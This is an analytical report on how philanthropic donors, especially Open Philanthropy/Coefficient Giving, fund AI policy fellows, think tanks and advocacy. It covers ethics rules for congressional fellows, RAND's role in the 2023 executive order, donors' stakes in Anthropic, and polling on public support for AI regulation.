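The founder of TechCongress repeated the Washington saying "personnel is policy" in its *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021). He started the fellowship because he had needed the kind of help it provides in 2013, when he had to advise Representative Henry Waxman on a cybersecurity bill as his aide.

Applicants to Horizon's fellowship answer written questions, give references, sit interviews and do a short paid work test. Selected fellows train part-time for about ten weeks in how government works and how to write for policymakers. They then approach the offices and think tanks that interest them, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Once a host accepts a fellow, Horizon pays the salary for up to two years and the host directs the work. Binghamton University's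 *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists base salaries for the 2027 class of $130,000 for fellows and more than $190,000 for senior fellows. By Horizon's count, over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

Horizon selects and trains its fellows but does not assign them to senators. Its donors cover the cost of hiring them, so an office that cannot afford an AI specialist can have one for free, but it must still pay for a housing specialist. This subsidy alone lets donors affect which subjects Congress has staff for, whatever the fellows believe.

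Two press accounts appear to have wrongly applied the rules for federal agencies to Congress. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* said that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in federal agencies, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the claim. The act's definition of a federal agency, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, includes the executive agencies, the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but it names no House or Senate office. The personnel office may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office does not much resemble any on the list.

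Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency head may borrow an employee from a nonprofit that advises, researches or teaches for governments. The loan can last up to two years and may be extended by two more. Since 1997, each agency has decided which nonprofits qualify, according to the Office of Personnel Management. The agency can pay all, part or none of the salary, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. Federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to the borrowed employee. Older official guidance, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, also required the employee to have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the lending organisation. Horizon starts paying salaries only when placements begin, so if that rule still applies, some of its agency fellows may have been placed under another legal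 authority.

Under its own rules, the House forbids members to accept private money or free services for official work, with an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. According to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a fellow should not have duties that benefit the sponsoring organisation, directly or indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's own knowledge. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company's scientist may join the Science Committee as a fellow and keep her company salary if she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company.

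The Senate has stricter rules for fellows than the House. *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that Senate fellows must stay off any subject where their work might so much as look like a conflict of interest. A fellow's supervisor must also tell the Senate Ethics Committee who pays the fellow and how much, while the House requires no such report, according to POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. POGO read 630 Senate forms, most of them from 2016 to 2018, and still found potential conflicts. Horizon did not exist then, so the weak enforcement predates the AI fellows.

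It is unclear how these rules apply to a philanthropic donor. The drug company in the House example would make money from a favourable law, whereas Horizon takes no policy positions and would gain little from any particular AI bill. The manual does not mention the sponsor's donors. Stretton's objection that fellows should avoid subjects in which their funders have policy interests therefore goes further than the House text. The Senate's rule on appearances, which applied to the four senators' fellows whom Bordelon described, is closer to Stretton's position. A supervisor reporting the source of a fellow's pay would presumably write "Horizon", so a reader of the form might never learn about Open Philanthropy.

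### Whom Horizon selected

Zwetsloot told Bordelon that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that fellows' views on those risks varied. Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said his organisation had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even when Horizon's founders were still Open Philanthropy consultants.

The August 2022 document that Bordelon found complicates the denial. It said the fellowship was open to people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, but also that no particular worldview was expected. This could be consistent with the denial, since welcoming people with one view does not mean excluding others. But a programme can gather like-minded people without screening anyone if they are the keenest to apply. Comparing the views of applicants, fellows and other newly hired policy staff could show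 whether this happened, but no such comparison is public.

The evidence about the fellows is mixed. The Washington Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It reported that some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation. It also found two whose work matched effective altruists' common goal of limiting sales of advanced chips to China. Horizon's profiles described one, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as "supporting export controls", and the other as researching the subject at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who also hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it.

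Many national-security conservatives want the same controls for their own reasons, so a fellow who supports the controls in a Republican office may be doing what the office already wanted. Showing influence would require a bill or clause that the office did not want until the fellow arrived.

### Schmidt Futures and the loan from CSET

Donors had paid for expertise inside the government before Open Philanthropy did. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) summarised a Politico investigation of Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture. Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salary of Marc Aidinoff while he worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he became chief of staff, and it had similar arrangements for other staff. The office's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Winters worked for a privacy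 group that opposed much of Schmidt's agenda, but the evidence of the payments came from Politico.

Venkatasubramanian, one of Open Philanthropy's critics, called its effort and Schmidt's "the same playbook". In both, private money paid for staff who worked on the donor's subjects. But Open Philanthropy funded its fellows through Horizon, and Heinrich's office described its fellow as working under senior aides, whereas Schmidt's money reached people inside a White House office that advised the president on science. If paying for staff gives a donor influence, Schmidt had the better opportunity to gain it.

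Benjamin Buchanan directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity before Matheny, CSET's founder, brought him into the Biden White House on loan under the 1970 act. Open Philanthropy had paid for most of CSET, but taxpayers paid for this loan. According to records that the Washington Examiner obtained, Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the chip export controls. He told the newspaper that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and had spent his whole career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI.

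Matheny already knew Buchanan from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, so his hiring of Buchanan on loan is evidence of a network. But it is poor evidence that a donor bought a policy, because Buchanan became a candidate through his interest in the subject.

### RAND and the October 2023 executive order

RAND's part in Biden's AI order is the best-documented case of a funded group shaping federal AI policy. Open Philanthropy gave RAND millions for emerging technology and biosecurity in the spring of 2023, and Good Ventures records a further gift in October, the month Biden signed the order. In April, RAND's Jeff Alstott was already circulating his licensing plan. On 19 September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about severe risks from AI, especially biological weapons, and made six policy recommendations. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony from Alstott and the other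 witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Biden signed the order six weeks later. Section 4 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards, and companies building the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. In December, Bordelon reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for Section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

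Cruz put the two accounts side by side in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He wrote that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations and that Matheny had openly admitted that RAND helped draft it. The Washington Examiner's quotation from an internal meeting in October 2023 supports a weaker claim, that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action Matheny expected the following week. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, though its researchers had given technical expertise on request. Cruz asked RAND for a detailed explanation by 27 September 2024, and it is unclear whether he got one.

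RAND contributed by all these accounts, though they differ on how much it wrote. Its staff had access that few outside groups had, most likely because Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House until 2022. The money did not give them that access, but it may have paid for the time they spent using it, since the April gift went partly to a research fund meant to inform policymakers. Open Philanthropy's $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center, which Alstott directed, came after July 2024, too late to have paid for the drafts.

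The match between Alstott's six recommendations and the order is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks. The White House may have adopted RAND's ideas, or it may have settled on much of Section 4 before the hearing. In the second case, Alstott, who was in touch with the people writing the order, was publicly recommending what they already planned. The number of matches also depends on how loosely one reads the recommendations. The order required reports but left out licensing, which Matheny had recommended to the House Science Committee and which was the subject of Alstott's April plan. A president would probably have needed Congress to set up a licensing system, so the omission is little evidence of how persuasive RAND was.

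Bordelon obtained a recording of a meeting at which some RAND employees objected to the organisation's AI work, and Schreckinger described a "wave of internal concern" that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruism's ideas. The employees' concern is better evidence than an opponent's suspicion because they knew how RAND normally worked. But they were worried about what the money might be doing, and the published accounts of the meeting include no finding that RAND changed. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its analysis and that the Open Philanthropy money had no bearing on its AI recommendations.

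Motive is even harder to establish. Matheny, who had also just become a trustee of Anthropic, had worried about these dangers for years, and so had the people in the movement whom Alstott's critics usually target. Bordelon told Schreckinger that even critics thought most of these people sincerely believed in existential risk from AI. If they did, RAND's advice in 2023 would probably have been similar under another donor, though with fewer people to write it. If some of the staff who worked on the drafts had moved to AI because of the grants, Open Philanthropy did change what RAND studied. The public record does not show which of these happened.

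Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, but the revocation left the AI Safety Institute in place. Fortune (2025) reported that by February the administration was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 people at the institute's parent agency. RAND had helped shape the order through officials its staff knew, and Trump replaced those officials.

### Conditions, renewal and independence policies

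Critics have not produced an Open Philanthropy grant agreement that required a particular conclusion, or shown that the funder withdrew a grant because it disliked a finding. Other facts also count against direct control. Much of the money was general support, which recipients can spend as they like, and Matheny decided how to spend the RAND gifts. Open Philanthropy renewed CSET's funding after Matheny left, although it had said in 2019 that his departure would make it reconsider.

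General support comes without conditions, but recipients still want another grant. A group that gets nine tenths of its income from one donor can guess what might displease that donor without being told. Bordelon said that money on this scale was difficult to refuse, and that policy people who doubted the focus on extinction had become reluctant to say so on the record. His sources were anonymous. Such a chilling effect is hard to confirm, because people also stay silent when they have nothing to say. It would be strongest where a group had little saved and one main donor, as CSET did, and weakest at the Future of Life Institute, whose donor could not take his gift back.

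The organisations responded with written policies. CSET says that it bases its research agenda on policymakers' questions and its own staff's judgement, and that it does not advocate for policies. Its employees must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work. Managers review the disclosures twice a year and whenever a project starts, and can take a researcher off a project. These disclosure rules would apply to an analyst who owned shares in a chip company, but they do not cover the interest that the whole staff had in Open Philanthropy's next grant.

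The other policies have similar limits. The Center for a New American Security takes no institutional positions and accepts money for purposes that fit its mission, so a donor can still choose among those purposes. Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. That would exclude a company that wanted a fellow to help defeat a bill, but not a donor who wanted more officials to understand AI and expected them to become worried about it.

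Levine had cited disagreement among grantees. CSET's spokeswoman said that some of its researchers emphasised AI's present harms, and some Horizon fellows wrote against apocalyptic arguments. These cases show that Open Philanthropy tolerated disagreement in groups it had already chosen, but not how it treated applicants who disagreed from the start. None of them concerns a grantee that attacked Open Philanthropy's central policy goals and then asked for more money.

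### A community that agreed without instructions

The main scholarly study of the field, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., *First Monday*, 2024), offers another explanation for why so many advisers sounded alike. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It examines four places where this community forms: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Members then carry the community's ideas into jobs at technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

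On this account, two advisers can give a senator the same advice without hearing from a donor, because they read the same forums and took the same career advice. Donors still matter because they pay for prizes and career programmes. The study credits Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund with strengthening the community and its influence on outsiders. It also notes that the community was "still going strong" after the fund collapsed, which suggests that it did not depend on any single donor, though Open Philanthropy kept funding it throughout.

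The study examines how the community maintains itself and was not designed to compare what funded and unfunded groups concluded. Two later papers draw on it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites its account of a small, close-knit group with outsized influence on policy, and warns of a monoculture in which members check one another's claims too little. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials and tests so that outsiders can challenge them. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which argues that the movement neglects anti-Black discrimination, cites the study for the idea that "overlapping funding networks" help bind the field together. Neither paper measures how much of the field's agreement is due to the funding.

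### Groups that the main donor would not fund

A donor can also shape a field by declining to fund groups. This influence is easy to miss, because a group that never opens publishes nothing that critics could trace to a donor. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, admitted in October 2025 that Good Ventures sometimes declined opportunities that Open Philanthropy's staff thought outstanding. As an example, it said that some conservative groups might do "influential and helpful work on AI policy" but might not suit Good Ventures.

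Coefficient Giving also estimated that it could usually direct outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures funded. The gap reflects both Good Ventures' refusals and the value of having several donors. But the estimate implies that the couple's preferences left some of the field's best opportunities, as their own advisers judged them, to other donors, of whom there were few in 2023.

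The refusals may have affected the field's politics more than its opinions about risk. If the largest donor avoids some conservative groups, the surviving organisations will lean away from conservatives, and Republican politicians will find fewer allies who sound like them. That makes it easier to portray AI safety as a partisan cause. Coefficient Giving attributes some of this distance to its view that right-of-centre groups do better with recognisably right-of-centre donors. The pattern did not extend to everything the donor paid for, since Horizon placed more people in Republican offices than in Democratic ones.

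Some grantees impose a limit of their own. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If a group will take at most a share c of its income from Good Ventures, and raises F from everyone else, the most it can accept is:

G = F × c / (1 − c)

If a group limits Good Ventures to half of its funding, each outside dollar allows one dollar from Good Ventures, which is the implicit match that Coefficient Giving describes. With a limit of one third, each outside dollar allows only 50 cents. With a limit of 80%, roughly the share eligible groups were getting in 2024, it allows four dollars. Such a limit protects a group's independence, but it also lets the group's smaller donors control its size. A conservative group that adopted the limit and found no conservative donors could accept nothing from Good Ventures,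 even if Moskovitz and Tuna were willing to pay.

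## Financial stakes: donors whose wealth is tied to AI companies

A donor has a financial stake when its wealth rises or falls with the companies that its grantees study or want regulated. One worry is that the donor profits from the rules its grantees propose, even if it leaves them alone. Another is that the field's income follows the share prices of AI companies, so a crash would cut the budgets of the groups that watch those companies. A donor that gives away all its profits addresses only the first worry.

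### The ties reported in 2023

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described most of the ties between Open Philanthropy's circle and two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only some of those ties gave anyone a financial interest in the companies.

| Tie | What it gave the donors or their associates |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI, 2017 | A board seat for Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, but no shares |
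| A $50m investment in Moskovitz's company Asana, led by OpenAI's Sam Altman, 2016 | No interest in OpenAI; Altman's group got shares in Asana |
| Moskovitz's part in Anthropic's $124m funding round, 2021 | Shares in Anthropic |
| Tallinn's part in the same round, which he led | Shares, and some say over who joined the board |
| Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy on Anthropic's board | One of four seats; Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest |
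| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | A family interest in Anthropic |
| RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors | A role in governing the company; RAND called him "financially disinterested" |

Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the OpenAI grant was for work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy (2017) described it at the time as general support of $10 million a year for three years, which began a partnership between the two organisations. Karnofsky and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for influence over the company and could not profit from the grant.

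Tallinn also wanted influence. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, an interview from spring 2023, he said he had invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". He began to worry about AI in March 2009, after a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on its dangers, and invested in DeepMind only later. He had doubts about Anthropic even as he funded it, because another competitor might speed up the race. He turned down a board seat and argued for giving it to Muehlhauser, who shared his concerns. By the time of the interview he thought the plan had failed, because Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded had not signed the open letter calling for a pause.

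The largest financial interest in the table probably belonged to the family of Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a Forbes estimate that each of the company's seven co-founders holds about 1.8% of it. At the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, that stake was worth about $6.8 billion. It was worth far less in 2023, when Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy.

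Open Philanthropy had a conflict-of-interest policy that covered gains to family members. Staff who investigated grants had to list their close relationships and financial interests, and Open Philanthropy's lawyers could bring in an independent reviewer or take someone off a grant. Staff could not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The policy suits cases such as an employee's spouse working for a grantee, but it is harder to apply to Anthropic, because a grant to another organisation for work on AI regulation could affect Anthropic's value. The public summary covers "team members" and does not mention the donors' own investments. It is unclear whether Karnofsky stood aside from grants for AI policy.

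### What happened to Moskovitz's shares

Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He said he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to address the safety of advanced AI. Nobody could have enforced that promise in 2023. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to a charity. The Washington Examiner says he did so to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, and Coacci says the charity would reinvest the returns.

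Transferring the shares to charity ended Moskovitz's chance of private profit, but the charity still gains if Anthropic's value rises. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, so if the charity kept the shares, they are probably worth several times as much as when it received them. Moskovitz and Tuna's giving may therefore depend more on Anthropic now than when critics first complained.

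### Would the donors have profited from licensing?

The profit argument rested mainly on the licensing proposal. Raji thought licensing would protect the leading companies, while Levine thought it would burden them first. If a licence cost $20 million a year in testing, security and legal work, a company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on it, and a company with $100 million would spend 20%. If only the most powerful models needed a licence, the smaller company would pay that 20% only when it tried to catch up with the leaders.

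A leading company gains overall if the business it would otherwise have lost to discouraged rivals is worth more than the $20 million. That was doubtful for Anthropic in 2023, when it was two years old. Licensing would have protected it from companies behind it, but its main competitors were Google and OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft. Both could easily have paid for a licence.

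The positions people took on licensing also fit the profit argument badly. Altman supported it, as did RAND's Matheny and Alstott, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded. The donors owned shares in Anthropic, yet people whose work they funded were asking for a rule that Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders, had publicly rejected. OpenAI wanted the rule, but Open Philanthropy had received no OpenAI shares for its grant.

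Clark's opposition is limited evidence, because he expressed it in a tweet and Anthropic would not comment on the record about its policy goals. A company can also benefit from a rule it opposes. OpenAI was connected to the Senate's licensing plan through Blumenthal's Horizon fellow, who had worked at the company immediately before joining his office, but this connection did not make money for the donors.

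Even if licensing had helped Anthropic, Moskovitz would have gained little. A donor's private gain, G, depends on the value of the stake, S, the proportion by which the rule raises it, r, and the share of the profit that the donor keeps, k:

G = S × r × k

Under Moskovitz's promise, k is zero, so he would gain nothing. If he had broken the promise and kept everything (k = 1), and licensing had raised the stake's 2025 value of $500 million by 10%, he would have gained 500 × 0.1 × 1 = $50 million. That is 0.25% of the $20 billion that he and Tuna held personally and in their foundation, and less than a tenth of what they gave away in 2025. They could have become richer much faster by giving less.

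Tallinn's case is less clear because his fortune was much smaller, so a stake of the same size would have mattered more to him. The size of his stake is not public. But his investment does not easily explain why he wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies may use to train new models, since the limit would have applied to Anthropic. He considered Anthropic's models too risky, even though he thought it the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen.

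The order of events also counts against profit as the original motive. Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk for six years, and CSET for two, before Anthropic existed. The Washington Examiner reported a similar suspicion about export controls on advanced chips, which Anthropic supported. Benjamin Buchanan, formerly of CSET, helped design those controls in the Biden White House. But the letter the Examiner cited as evidence of Anthropic's support dates from 2025, long after Buchanan had done that work. The dates don't rule out that the donors came to care about Anthropic's fortunes once they owned part of it.

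The argument about incumbents is stronger now than it was in 2023, because Anthropic has become one. In October 2025 David Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to serve the firms it is supposed to control. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge. Anthropic has since given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation. Sacks's accusation concerns what a company does with its own money, so its validity doesn't depend on Open Philanthropy.

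### When a donor's fortune collapses

FTX's bankruptcy quickly affected the organisations that the FTX Future Fund supported. Some had made plans around promised grants that never arrived. Others had to return some of the money they had received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can reclaim certain earlier payments for the people it owes. In FTX's case, many of those people were customers whose deposits had disappeared.

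FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic, after Moskovitz and Tallinn invested. Fortune (2025) reports that the stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers. This was more than 27 times the roughly $32 million that the Future Fund awarded to AI safety in 2022. Although the AI investment had done well, the grants stopped because of fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange.

This makes FTX an imperfect guide to the risk from AI shares. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and wrote about Anthropic's expected listing, told Transformer that nobody would reclaim donations from legitimately earned shares even if the whole industry collapsed. Grantees would lose future funding but keep the money they had already received, and the harm would depend on their savings.

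Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, survived such a gap. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, Redwood's income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, mostly from its reserves, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. The drop in income may only reflect the timing of large grants. In November 2025, Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving.

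### The new AI fortunes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. If each still owns 1.8%, the pledges are worth about $151 billion (0.8 × 7 × 0.018 × $1.5 trillion). In February the same calculation gave roughly $38 billion. The true figure is probably lower than $151 billion, because new shares issued since February will have reduced the founders' percentages.

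In October Anthropic also promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund that it will wholly own. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) put the gift at around $70 billion, and at the listing valuation it comes to $75 billion. According to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. That rule would stop the fund from paying for a campaign in Congress, but it would not obviously stop a grant to a think tank that writes about AI regulation. The think tank would then be taking money from a company whose regulation it studies.

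The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and appoints the company's board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, much of that exists only on paper, and the foundation's early grants included a $40.5 million round for civic engagement and workforce training. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called that round embarrassingly small for an organisation with its resources.

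Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that donors' wealth from AI companies could produce roughly $40 billion in grants a year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He used a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who assumed that donors would spend 10% of their assets each year. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 debate in Asterisk, he put the assets at perhaps $400 billion and warned that both numbers were highly uncertain because they depended on the value of two volatile companies.

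Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in the same debate that the money might move much more slowly. Rich Americans have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. Private foundations must pay out about 5%, and donor-advised funds have no minimum at all. Berger replied that donor-advised funds actually pay out around 20% on average, though Reich noted that the industry does not publish figures for each fund. The range of outcomes is wide:

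| Share of assets given each year | With $400bn in assets | If both companies lose half their value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ransohoff's assumption) | $40bn | $20bn |
| 5% (private foundations' minimum) | $20bn | $10bn |
| 1.5% (top of Reich's range for the rich) | $6bn | $3bn |

Most of this would go to other causes, such as global health. If AI safety received 5%, it would get $2 billion a year in the most generous case, more than the whole field expects from all funders in 2026. In the least generous case it would get $150 million.

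### Independent donors with the same shares

Berger expects new donors to follow the advice of organisations like his in giving well under half of their money. About half of the new money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which he says will make its own decisions. He told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Groups that Coefficient Giving rejects will have more places to apply.

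Some donors may be less independent than their number implies. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, says the grantmaker advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Staff also move between the grantmaker and the companies. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, and Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes his move there to help shape the character of its AI model, Claude. The OpenAI Foundation hired Coefficient Giving's Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on AI and disease.

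If AI share prices fell, what the donors own would matter more than whether they make their decisions separately. The earlier concentration index would count ten equal donors as ten, but if all ten held Anthropic shares, they would become poorer together. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) calls independent scrutiny of the leading companies "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The older money offers some protection, but less than it seems to, because Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds advanced AI.

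Donations from people with AI fortunes still help the field, provided that nobody treats them as permanent. Suppose the field receives $1.5 billion a year from donors with no AI shares and $2 billion from donors with AI fortunes. If the shares fall by half and the second group cuts its giving in proportion, the total drops from $3.5 billion to $2.5 billion, which is still $1 billion more than the field would have had without that group. The drop would do damage if organizations had hired staff on the assumption of $3.5 billion, or if longstanding donors had moved to other causes because AI safety looked well funded.

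There is even an argument for holding AI shares on purpose. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise, giving safety groups more money when they need it most. But a law that forced the companies to slow down would probably lower the shares' value, so the groups that won it might lose part of their own funding. Donors who understood this would have a reason to prefer research and testing to campaigns for a halt, even if they gave away every dollar.

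Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has publicly claimed that Coefficient Giving does not fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. But Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was wary of paying for advocacy before Anthropic existed, which could also explain the refusal. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, wrote that groups such as PauseAI were unlikely to receive much Anthropic money, while nonprofits whose work makes the company look responsible could receive a great deal.

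Tallinn's support for SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, is a small test of whether an investor's funding leads to lenient ratings. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he is SaferAI's main funder and that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The falling scores are a sign of independence, although nobody knows how a rater with different donors would have scored the company.

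Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on it, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Those nonprofits have different rules about money from AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety and two other groups had published no policy on donations from the companies' employees. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has turned down donations to protect its impartiality, but it needs the companies' permission to test models before release.

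## Constituency: who else supported AI safety policy

A group can get all its money from one rich donor and still have a constituency among the public. Four signs of a constituency are agreement in polls, how important people consider the issue, membership or small donations, and votes. Each is stronger evidence than the one before because it takes more commitment from a supporter.

| Sign | What a supporter does | Usual measure | How it can mislead |
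|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Answers a pollster | Share who favour a policy | The pollster raised the subject, and an answer costs nothing |
| Salience | Puts the issue ahead of others | Share who name it as the most important problem | People can care a good deal about an issue they never rank first |
| Membership and small donations | Gives time or money | Paying members, volunteers, number of small gifts | A few committed people can look like many |
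| Votes | Gives up a party or candidate over the issue | Ballot measures and elections | Voters choose candidates for many reasons at once |

Causes that most people agree with often have low salience, few members and few votes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, defines salience as an issue's rank among the problems people consider important. It notes that most people favour strong rules on AI but rank the subject low against other issues.

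A politician who supports a policy gains or loses votes according to how many people would act on their opinion:

net gain = f × p − o × q

The votes a senator gains or loses by backing a policy depend on how many voters favour or oppose it, and on what proportion of each group would change their vote over it. Suppose 72% of voters want to slow AI down and 12% want to speed it up, as in one poll from 2023. If one supporter in a hundred would switch votes over the issue, a senator who backs a slowdown gains 0.72 of a percentage point. If one opponent in ten would switch, she loses 1.2 points. She ends up about half a point worse off, although six times as many voters agree with her as disagree.

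### What people told pollsters in 2023

Pew Research Center and Ipsos, which polls for Reuters, had no stake in AI policy, but other polls came from groups that did. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, commissioned polling from YouGov. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* said that the field lacked an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion". Rethink Priorities ran its own surveys. Tallinn's fund later supported AIPI, and Good Ventures paid for much of Rethink Priorities' other work, so both groups had ties to donors who funded the policy work whose public support they were helping to measure.

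AI Impacts, which researches the long-term effects of AI, summarised about 28 polls from that year in *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). The table combines some of its figures with figures from Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future*, which covers the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

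| Pollster | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | | | |
| Pew Research Center | 11,201 adults, 31 July to 6 August | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited, 36% equally both |
| Ipsos for Reuters (The Hill) | Adults, May | Whether AI threatens humanity's future | 61% agree, 22% disagree, 17% unsure |
| **Other sponsors** | | | |
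| YouGov for AIPI | 1,001 voters, 18 to 21 July | Whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 76% agree |
| YouGov for AIPI (AI Impacts) | Voters | Slow AI down or develop it more quickly | 72% slow down, 12% more quickly |
| Public First (AI Impacts) | Public | Slow down, keep the same pace or accelerate | 33% slow down, 39% same pace, 11% accelerate |
| AIMS survey | Public | Pace of AI development | 49% too fast, 30% fine, 2.5% too slow, 19% uncertain |

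Public First, a British research company unrelated to the American political group of the same name, found much less support for slowing AI down than AIPI did, probably mainly because it let people choose the present pace, and 39% did. Among people who wanted a change of pace, 75% in Public First's poll (33 of 44 percentage points) preferred slowing down, compared with 86% in AIPI's (72 of 84). Both polls found that far more people wanted to slow AI down than speed it up, but a politician who read only AIPI's figure would overestimate how many people wanted the pace to change.

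AIPI was also careless in reporting its results. Its press release compares the 72% with 8% who wanted to speed up, but AI Impacts gives 12% for that question. It gives 8% for a different question, in which 82% preferred to go "slowly and deliberately". The release also gives both 83% and 86% as the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. These errors are small, and the poll points in the same direction as Ipsos's.

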